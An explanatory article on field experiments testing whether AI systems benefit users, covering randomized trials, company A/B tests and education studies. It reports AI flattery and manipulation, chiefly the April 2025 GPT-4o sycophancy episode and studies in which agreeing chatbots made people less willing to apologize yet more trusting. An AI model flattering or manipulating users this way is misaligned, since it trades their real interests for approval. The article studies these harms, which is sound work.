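# Field experiments on whether deployed AI systems benefit their users

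## What a field experiment can say about benefit

In a field experiment on an AI system, researchers randomly give some people the system, or one feature of it, in their ordinary school, clinic, job or daily life, and compare how they fare with how others fare without it. Medical researchers and economists have long used random assignment to evaluate drugs and social programmes, and in recent years researchers have applied it to chatbots, AI tutors and diagnostic software. When researchers can't randomize, they look for a natural experiment, such as a rollout, ban or outage that leaves some people with the AI and others without it.

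Most tests of AI systems check whether they do harm, such as by explaining how to build a bomb, insulting users or giving reckless medical advice. A system can pass all these tests and still not benefit its users. For example, a tutoring program may never produce an offensive word, yet teach its pupils nothing they wouldn't have learned without it.

### Harmless and helpful as separate aims

AI developers have distinguished helping people from not harming them since at least 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". In their definition, a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests, and a harmless one always tries to avoid harming them. They recognized that the two are equivalent if harm is never in a person's interest and failing to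 do something in a person's interest always counts as harm. They kept both because in practice it is easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a separate data-collection task for each. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies; in the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad ones.

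These definitions concern what the assistant tries to do, and the crowdworkers judged replies. That makes sense for training, since a developer cannot wait a school year to score an answer. But someone who calls a reply helpful is predicting its effect on a person, and can be wrong.

A field experiment needs to define "harmless" and "beneficial" by what happens to people. An AI system is *harmless* when the evidence rules out a loss to its users larger than a small, stated margin. It is *beneficial* when the evidence shows that users did better than they otherwise would have on an outcome that matters to them.

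### What offline tests leave out

Some benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or situations) do try to measure benefits. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran ten leading models through 48,540 simulated conversations for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, with one language model playing the user and another judging the transcript. They scored good and bad conduct separately. The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1%. On physical health, the figures were 72.9% and 34.9%. So the same product can show both conduct that looks helpful and conduct that looks harmful. But the conversations involved no real users, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that anyone becomes more autonomous.

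Researchers run offline tests without users, and often on a slightly different product from the one users get. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems through both the programming interface that benchmarks normally use and the chat website that the public uses. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the programming interface. Answers can also differ between offline tests and personal accounts. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste set prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time offline and 35% of the time in people's accounts.

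Testers could narrow those gaps by testing the real website with realistic accounts, but real users are harder to imitate. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

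In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users then left it out of their answer. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were a poor predictor of how well users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% in the experiment. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with simulated users, the scores rose and correlated only weakly with those of the real users.

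That study used models from 2024 and nobody in it was ill, so it is poor evidence about what a current chatbot does for patients. The gap also doesn't always appear. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a trial with 68 students, the top diagnosis was correct 77.5% of the time for those with a language model and 32.4% for the control group. In another trial, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Across the three studies, using a strong model led to a loss, a large gain and roughly no change, and nobody could have predicted which from the model's score when working alone.

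### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

The effect of an AI system on a person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is how the person fares with the system and Y(0) is how the same person would have fared without it over the same period. No one can observe both outcomes for the same person. For example, if a pupil uses an AI tutor all spring, we can't observe how that pupil would have done that spring without it.

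Suppose, though, that an all-knowing observer could fill in both columns for four pupils. The exam scores are invented.

| Pupil | With AI | Without AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| B | 60 | 65 | −5 |
| C | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| D | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| Average | 65 | 62.5 | +2.5 |

If pupils choose whether to use the tutor, only A and C might use it. A researcher would then see an average of 75 among users and 60 among non-users, and might attribute the 15-point difference to the tutor. But the tutor raised the average for A and C by only ten points. Without it, they would still have averaged five points more than B and D.

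Now let the researcher pick the two AI pupils by lot. There are six possible pairs. The resulting estimates run from −10 to +15, and their average is exactly 2.5, the true average effect. A lottery takes no account of who is strong or who stands to gain, so across repeated draws the two groups would have done equally well without the AI. In symbols, with E for the average expected over those draws:

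E[Y | assigned the AI] − E[Y | not assigned it] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The estimate from any single draw with four pupils can still be badly wrong. Trials therefore need many people, and researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

The argument depends on conditions that are harder to meet when testing AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of such trials. The experts described models that changed mid-study and control groups that could get access to the AI anyway. The lottery also keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the trial. If the pupils whom the tutor frustrates drop out before the exam, the remaining groups no longer match. This loss of participants before measurement is called attrition. Spillovers (effects of one person's AI use on someone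 else) and the Hawthorne effect (changes in behavior caused by being studied) can also distort the results.

### The offer and the use

Researchers can usually assign only who is offered the AI, not who uses it. Some people with a free account never log in, and some without one find another chatbot. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of being offered the AI, whether or not people use it. The *complier effect* is the average effect of using the AI on people who use it because of the offer.

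Suppose a school district offers an AI tutor to a random half of its pupils. Of the pupils offered the tutor, 60% use it, compared with 10% of the others. Test scores are 0.10 standard deviations (SD) higher in the offered group, and this difference is the intention-to-treat effect. The SD measures how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.10 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

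To get from there to the complier effect, divide the pupils into those who would use the tutor either way (10%), those who would not use it even with the offer (40%), and those whom the offer moves into use (50%). If the offer changes nothing for pupils whose use stays the same, the whole difference must come from the 50% who responded:

complier effect = 0.10 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 SD

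The assumption is that the offer affects scores only by getting people to use the AI, and it fails easily. For example, if the offer comes with a study-skills session that lifts every offered pupil by 0.04 SD, the tutor accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.10 SD, and the true complier effect is 0.12 SD. The assumption also fails if the offer turns light users into heavy ones, because the calculation treats those pupils as unaffected. The calculation also requires that the offer not discourage anyone who would otherwise have used the AI from using it, which is usually safe to assume.

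A district deciding whether to buy licences wants the intention-to-treat effect, because some pupils who are offered the tutor won't use it. A pupil deciding whether to use the tutor may care more about the complier effect, though this doesn't directly measure how the tutor affects enthusiasts who would have used it without the offer.

### Harmless, beneficial, or neither

With a harm margin of 0.10 SD, a trial might end in any of these ways. Positive numbers favor the AI.

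| Confidence interval (SD) | Harmless? | Beneficial? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.18 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | No |
| −0.30 to 0.20 | No | No |
| −0.08 to −0.02 | Yes, within the margin | No: slightly worse |
| −0.25 to −0.12 | No | No: worse |

To show benefit, the whole interval must lie above zero, and to show harmlessness, it must lie above −0.10. An interval from −0.05 to 0.15 shows harmlessness but not benefit. The logic comes from drug trials that test whether a new treatment is "not unacceptably worse" than an old one, which Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass*. They also point out the oddity that a product can be reliably worse and still fall inside the margin, as in the fourth row.

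A report of "no significant harm" establishes neither property. It means only that the confidence interval includes zero or lies above it. An interval from −0.30 to 0.20 meets that condition but still leaves a serious loss possible. Axelsson (2025) notes in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that failure to find a difference may reflect too little data. With 20 people in each group, the interval typically extends about 0.6 SD either side of the estimate, so the experiment could miss even a large harm. Reducing that margin to 0.10 SD takes roughly 770 people per group.

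The margin is a judgment about what loss is too small to matter, and researchers have to state it before they see the results. Axelsson argues that researchers who celebrate a gain of 0.15 SD cannot dismiss a loss of the same size. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, apply the margin to gains as well, arguing that a treatment which is statistically better by less than the margin is not clinically superior. An AI tutor with an interval from 0.01 to 0.07 SD has shown a gain, but a district that set a margin of 0.10 SD has already judged a difference of that size too small to matter.

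*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. The main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and that surfaced before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is just under 1.20, the limit the researchers had set for counting AI-supported reading as no worse than standard reading. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show a benefit on this outcome. Screening did catch a larger share of cancers with AI, 80.5% compared with 73.8%.

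Careless work makes it easier to conclude that a treatment does no harm. Schumi and Wittes imagine a botched trial in which half of each group gets the new treatment and half gets the old. The groups will look alike, and the new treatment will pass however bad it is. Low take-up has the same effect in AI trials. Suppose a chatbot lowers outcomes by 0.20 SD among compliers, the people who use it because they were offered it, but they make up only 10% of the sample. The intention-to-treat effect is then −0.02 SD, and a large trial might give an interval from −0.07 to 0.03, well inside the margin. Dividing by the 10% gives a complier interval of roughly −0.70 to 0.30, which rules out very little. Some researchers respond by analyzing only the people who followed the plan, but Axelsson warns that this lets self-selection back in. The complier calculation avoids that problem because it compares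 everyone in the groups to which they were randomly assigned.

### Compared with what, and on which outcome

The *comparator* is what the control group gets, which may be nothing, usual practice, another tool or human help. An AI tutor might help students more than no tutoring but less than a trained human tutor. In the study by Bean and colleagues, most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge, so the chatbots failed to beat what people already had. They might have looked better against no help at all. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about coding assistants, noting that programmers already had autocomplete.

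As more people use chatbots on their own, it becomes harder to find a control group "without AI", and trials increasingly compare one AI product with whatever others people already use. A series of lenient comparisons can also hide a decline, a problem drug researchers call "biocreep". A school might replace human tutoring with an AI tutor that is 0.08 SD worse, then replace that with a cheaper one that is another 0.08 SD worse. Each replacement would pass a test that allows a loss of up to 0.10 SD, but the pupils would end up 0.16 SD down.

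Researchers must also choose what to measure. A *process outcome* describes the work along the way, such as the quality of a doctor's notes or a student's practice score. A *final outcome* is what the person wanted from the work, such as recovery, lasting knowledge or income. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) caution that AI can change the task itself, so that scores rise without any gain in human capability. Practice scores earned while using the AI are clearly at risk of this. Time spent in an app is even weaker evidence of benefit, since people may use a product heavily without being better off.

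The mammography trial's outcomes differed in how closely they reflected what patients care about. Detecting more cancers is a step in the process, fewer interval cancers would be more direct evidence of benefit, and fewer deaths from breast cancer would be more direct still. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, the finding of cancers that would never have caused trouble. It is reasonable not to measure deaths, because they take years to accumulate and the software may be obsolete by then. A process outcome is most useful where other research has already linked it to the final outcome.

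### What an average hides

The average effect in the table of four pupils was +2.5, yet two of them lost 5 points. The average would have been the same if all four had gained 2.5. A larger trial does not solve this problem, because each pupil still supplies only one of the two scores.

Comparing pass rates gives the AI's average effect, but only a range for how many pupils it helped or harmed. Suppose 60% of pupils pass with the AI and 50% pass without it. The AI may have helped 10% of pupils to pass and harmed none, or it may have helped 50% to pass and caused 40% to fail. Both possibilities fit the data, as does everything in between. A system can therefore be harmless on average, with a narrow confidence interval, and still be bad for a sizeable minority.

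Researchers can learn something about who benefits by estimating the average effect separately for groups such as beginners and experts, provided they name the groups beforehand and recruit enough people in each. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought skill with AI was especially important in these comparisons, and one expected complete novices to gain little until they had spent some months learning to use the tools. But a group average can still hide differences between the people in the group. Where tasks start afresh each time, as with drafting routine emails, a researcher can switch the AI on and off at random for the same worker over many days and estimate the effect on that worker much more closely. This does not work for learning, because a pupil who has learned algebra with the AI cannot then learn it afresh without it.

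## Company A/B tests and the difference between what users choose and what serves them

Chatbot companies constantly run field experiments to decide which version of a product to release. In an A/B test, a company randomly splits some of its users into two groups, gives one group the current version (A) and the other a changed version (B), and compares what the groups do over the following days. The change may be a new model or an edit to one line of the model's hidden instructions. Users may have agreed to take part only by accepting the terms of service.

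Company A/B tests are the most common kind of field experiment on AI. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) draws on 27 of them, with 489 comparisons between versions of a single assistant.

### What the tests measure

Most A/B tests measure what the company can log automatically. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise engagement, which was split into "breadth" and "depth". Meta tested eight new models for seven days each, and seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Other teams count the days per week that someone uses the product, sessions per user and clicks on suggested opening messages, as in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026).

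Some companies also collect ratings. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports tests of coding agents in which users scored the agent from 1 to 5. The researchers randomized by conversation, so the same person could get both versions, and the tests can't show how either version affects a user over several months.

Company A/B tests nearly always compare one version of an AI with another. Suppose the current version of a study app lowers exam scores by five points compared with no app, and a new version lowers them by three. An A/B test that measured exam scores would show the new version to be two points better, and the company would release it, although pupils would do better without either. The company could find this out by withholding the app from a random group of pupils, but it would lose some usage.

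A/B tests can also measure something closer to what the user wanted. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of a customer-support assistant on 2,674 users. The new version cut the share of replies that routed a user to a human agent at the user's request from 5.6% to 3.1%. The share of customers who solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to 12. The test had enough users to detect a change in the assistant's replies but too few to show whether customers were better off. Companies that want quick answers therefore have a reason to rely on measures of the assistant's replies.

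### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

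OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several reward signals and adjusting the models to produce more replies that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, the offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Four employees said these users were also more likely to come back daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). But some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the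 problem. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI went with the numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update on April 24 and 25. Users complained immediately, and on April 27 the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said the release was "the wrong call".

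Nothing in either account suggests that the randomization failed. The users in the test probably preferred the new version, but OpenAI was wrong to infer that it was better for them. It is less clear why the wider public reacted so differently. The test's averages may have hidden a minority who hated the change, or users may have liked the praise at first and found it grating within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, supports the second explanation, because it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

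OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release and let some users try new models early. It also said it would block a release over bad behavior even if the A/B results looked good. That August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for. But it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

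### Predicting who will come back

Live tests take days and use up traffic, so companies also try to predict the results. Li and colleagues, who work at Meta, trained a classifier on past conversations to estimate whether a user would return for a new session within six hours. They ran each candidate version of the assistant on 4,832 stored conversations, scored its replies with the classifier, and combined the scores with other information about the candidate to predict its effect on engagement over seven days.

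They then checked the predictions against 113 comparisons from later A/B tests. The system predicted a clear rise or fall in engagement in 75 of them. The tests showed a clear change in the same direction in 58 of these and no clear difference in the other 17. The system never got the direction wrong, while the classifier's score alone got it wrong 31 times.

Li and colleagues state that "engagement is not user welfare". A user may return within six hours because the assistant helped, or because its first answer didn't work. They therefore recommend using the predictions to choose which versions to test, and leaving release decisions to live experiments and human review. Even then, a version that helps people without bringing them back sooner may never reach a live test. The live tests also measure engagement, so they won't necessarily correct the error.

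The case for using return visits is stronger when the benefit takes time. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) work on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They argue that nobody can benefit from a course of support after abandoning it, and that people who use Ash more also improve more on a depression questionnaire. The link between use and improvement is only a correlation, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep going. They use return visits because the questionnaire is a burden on users and many stop answering it, while the software logs every return.

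Their simulations also show how the measure can go wrong. When the system chose replies only by how likely the user was to agree with them, predicted retention rose 95% as much as it did with the full mix of 26 signals. Simulated users showed fewer signs of distress when the system favored agreement and appreciation, but they also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. The company trained its product on the full mix, and in a live A/B test retention rose along with markers of therapeutic progress, such as users gaining an insight.

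### Flattery that people prefer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what people thought of flattering replies and how the replies affected them in the same experiments. The researchers first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

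In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. A company that ran this as an A/B test, with ratings and return visits as its metrics, would have released the sycophantic version.

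The evidence that sycophancy harms users is weaker than the evidence that they prefer it. Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with one that disapproved of what the user had done, and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been right, and a person who was wronged may have no reason to apologize. The researchers also measured intentions right after one conversation, so they did not learn whether anyone made up with a friend. Other researchers have since run trials in which people use a sycophantic chatbot for a month.

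Ratings in ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that those the researchers flagged as potentially disempowering for the user got thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. The paper leaves open whether this reflects a flaw in short-term ratings or a genuine wish to let someone else decide.

### A model of users who want two things

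*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses an analogy to explain how a well-meaning company's own data can mislead it. A host sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, assuming that the guest loves chips, but the guest wishes someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

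Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting, while the reflective self weighs the item's value against the time it takes. They count the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The items are posts or videos, but they could also be replies from a chatbot.

Suppose each item is worth 1.6 units to the reflective self and takes time worth 1 unit, for a net gain of 0.6. After each item, the reflective self has an 80% chance of still being interested. Its interest then lasts five items on average, so the session is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3 units.

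Now suppose that after each item there is also a probability *p* that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user goes through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes 1 unit of time. Writing *v* for the value of an item, *W* for the value of the time and *q* for the chance of continued interest:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

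net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

At *p* = 0.5, one wasted item lengthens the session to six items and reduces the benefit to 2. At *p* = 0.75, three wasted items lengthen the session to eight and reduce the benefit to zero. If the company makes the items any more tempting, the reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app, so engagement falls from eight items to none.

The company could also lengthen sessions by holding the reflective self's interest for longer, which means raising *q* and leaving *p* at zero:

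| Average session length | Benefit if interest lasts longer | Benefit if items are more tempting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 3.0 | 3 |
| 6 items | 3.6 | 2 |
| 8 items | 4.8 | 0 |

A company that sees only the first column can't tell which of the other two it is producing. This happens even if its only aim is to make users happy, so removing the profit motive would not solve it. The two causes can also mix. If more tempting items are also somewhat more valuable, benefit and engagement may rise together for a while before benefit starts to fall.

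In this model, return visits are better evidence than session length because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit. In the last column, the user keeps opening the app while the benefit shrinks from 3 to zero. The model's users also predict their benefit correctly, whereas a real user who underestimates the wasted time could keep returning even though the app leaves them worse off.

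### Five measures of a person's interests

Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and talks it over with a chatbot every evening for a week. A researcher could judge whether the chatbot served him by looking at whether he came back to it, how he rated the replies, how he says his life is going, whether he and his sister made up, or whether he would approve of the chatbot's influence on him after thinking it over.

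A user's choice to come back is easy to record, and the researcher doesn't need to know what the user wanted. Users also know things that researchers don't, such as what else they could have done with their time. Economists who ask how much money people would want in return for giving up AI are also measuring choice, but their method shows how strong the preference is. The weakness of all these measures is that people choose on impulse, or on mistaken beliefs about what a product does for them.

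Satisfaction ratings are more specific, since they can show which reply a user disliked. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the user gives it before acting on the advice. If he was advised to stop speaking to his sister, he may like the advice that evening, before he knows how following it will turn out. Asking him again a month later would help, although by then he may have forgotten the conversation or want to defend what he did.

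Asking users about their well-being can reveal harms that don't show up inside the product, such as lost sleep or neglected friends. But one chatbot is a small part of most people's lives, so a trial needs many participants to detect an effect. Those who are doing badly may also stop answering. In a joint study with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT went with worse outcomes, but cautioned that this was only a correlation. Measures of well-being can also miss what a person is trying to achieve. For example, a student may have a miserable month finishing a thesis and be glad to have done it.

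Objective results, such as a reconciliation, a passed exam or a higher income, don't depend on whether the user enjoyed the product. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) likewise recommends that business customers judge AI by "work accomplished" rather than by seats purchased or active users. But someone has to choose which result to measure. If a user's sister is abusive, a researcher who counts reconciliation as success will penalize a chatbot for good advice. Many conversations also have no obvious result to count.

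What a user would endorse on reflection comes closest to what most people mean by the user's interests. Kleinberg and colleagues build this into their model, and *Who's in Charge?* similarly describes the harm as disempowerment that people would regret. It is also the hardest to observe. The chatbot may have influenced the judgment that researchers ask the user for, as when participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues came away more convinced that they were right. Researchers who instead infer what the user would think if better informed may end up describing their own opinions.

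When users share a clear aim, as pupils preparing for an exam do, the best main outcome is an objective result, such as their exam scores. When aims differ, researchers could ask users at the start what they want from the AI and check some weeks later whether they got it. They could also ask about well-being to catch side effects. Return visits and ratings would still help explain the result, but neither can show that an AI system benefits its users.

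### The charge of paternalism

Some people think companies and researchers shouldn't question whether users' choices serve them. When OpenAI employees argued in 2020 about supplying the company's technology to Replika, an app for creating AI friends, some held that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The same dispute returned on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less sycophantic model, and many users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people deserve several months' notice before a company removes a model they are attached to. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, then announced that it would retire it permanently on February 13, 2026. By then 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people, and some of them objected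 again.

These users had tried both models, and many had thought about which they wanted. An outsider needs good evidence to tell them they are mistaken about their own interests, and an average effect from a trial is weak evidence about any one of them. Comfort and company are also real benefits, even if they don't improve exam results.

The objection is much weaker against measuring welfare than against restricting choice. If a trial finds that a chatbot makes people less willing to apologize, they can still use it, and they will be better informed when they do. That information matters because flattery can be hard to recognize. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Companies also can't avoid choosing for users, since most people keep the default version. An A/B test decided by average engagement overrides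 everyone who preferred the losing version.

Some of the conflict may also be avoidable. Many people who missed GPT-4o complained that its successors were cold. Cheng and colleagues tested warmth separately from sycophancy and found that whether a reply sounded warm or machine-like did not significantly affect how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A company could therefore try offering those users a friendlier chatbot that still tells them when they are in the wrong.

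## Education trials that test students without the AI

Students preparing for an exam share a clear aim, so researchers can check whether an AI system helped them reach it. Researchers need an unassisted test for this, which students take without the AI after working with it for a time. A score earned with the AI reflects both the student's knowledge and the AI's output, so a student who copies every answer can do well without learning anything.

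### Better practice, worse exams

A trial in a Turkish high school shows that assisted and unassisted scores can differ widely. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand students in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems, then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

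The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Control classes used their textbook and notes. "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4. "GPT Tutor" classes had the same model with longer hidden instructions, which contained the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and directions to give hints without giving away the answer.

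*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the first version of the paper, gives the estimated effects. Adding them to the control group's averages produces these scores:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group during practice and 17% lower on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher during practice and about the same as the control group on the exam.

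Copying alone could explain why the GPT Base group did better during practice. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The researchers asked GPT Base that question ten times for each problem, and it answered correctly 51% of the time. A student who only copied its answers would have got about half the problems right, far more than the control group did.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that the practice was for. They also tested whether students did worse on the exam because they had learned the model's mistakes. On practice problems where GPT Base tended to make logical errors, its users' scores fell steeply, but their loss on the matching exam problems was not detectably larger. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, so students now run less risk of learning a wrong method, but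 copying is more likely to give them the right answer than it was in 2023.

GPT Tutor removed the loss, but the trial can't show which of its features did so, because it differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld answers, and it was given the correct answers. Its effect on the exam was about −0.01 SD, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.08, so with a harm margin of 0.10 SD the trial narrowly fails to show that GPT Tutor was harmless. Students who used it scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but their exam scores an hour later were not detectably different.

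Students were too optimistic about the AI's effect on them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, this was true even of high achievers.

Some trials test students only while they have the AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports one with more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan, who wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop. Researchers randomly gave class groups access to ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither. Students with ChatGPT scored almost one point higher on a five-point scale. The training did not raise scores, but it led students to produce a wider range of ideas, which did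 not count toward their scores.

The trial shows that first-year students hand in better marketing plans when they have ChatGPT. It can't show whether they became better at marketing, because they didn't write a second plan without it. OpenAI partly acknowledges this, noting that polished final answers are now weaker evidence of what a student understands.

### A gain across 19 universities

Unlike the Turkish trial, a much larger one found that AI tools designed by instructors improved learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their students, and gave them technical support. Some instructors built tutors for exam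 practice or coaches that asked Socratic questions, and others had students interview AI-simulated managers. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would start using their tools immediately and which would wait a term.

The researchers measured learning mostly with proctored pen-and-paper exams. Because there were so few classes and they differed a good deal, a lottery could easily have put the stronger ones in one group. The researchers therefore used a *difference-in-differences* method, which compares how much each group changed from its own past results. Suppose the average score rises from 70 to 76 in classes that start using the AI now, and from 74 to 76 in classes that wait. The first group gained six points and the second gained two, so the method estimates an effect of four points, whereas this year's scores alone would show none. The method assumes that the two groups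 would have changed by the same amount without the AI, which is much more plausible when a lottery assigns the groups.

The estimated gain was 0.32 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, or about the 52nd to the 72nd percentile. The interval is wide because the lottery assigned whole classes. The estimate used 44 class-terms (one class in one term) from the experiment and 67 from earlier years, after the researchers excluded classes that had changed their teaching or exams or that allowed AI in exams.

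The trial shows a benefit by the standard set out earlier, but it included only instructors who volunteered and were willing to build and repair their own software. One reported changing a prompt several times because the chatbot kept giving away answers. An instructor who puts in that much work may also teach with more energy that term, and the estimate includes any such effect.

Li and colleagues credit the result to letting instructors design the tools, and contrast this with trials in which researchers imposed one chatbot on everyone. They may be right, but their trial had no group using a standard chatbot, so it can't test that explanation. They also acknowledge that they had too few classes to tell which tools worked.

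Students' approval was again a poor guide to whether the AI helped them, and two measures of it gave different results. The researchers found no detectable change in course ratings (−0.11 SD, interval −0.31 to 0.10) or in engagement, measured by records such as attendance and homework completion (−0.07 SD, interval −0.35 to 0.20). In a separate survey of the classes with AI, students who said the tools had improved the course outnumbered those who said the opposite by 16 to one, but only 41% of students answered and the survey had no control group.

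### Tutoring and delegating

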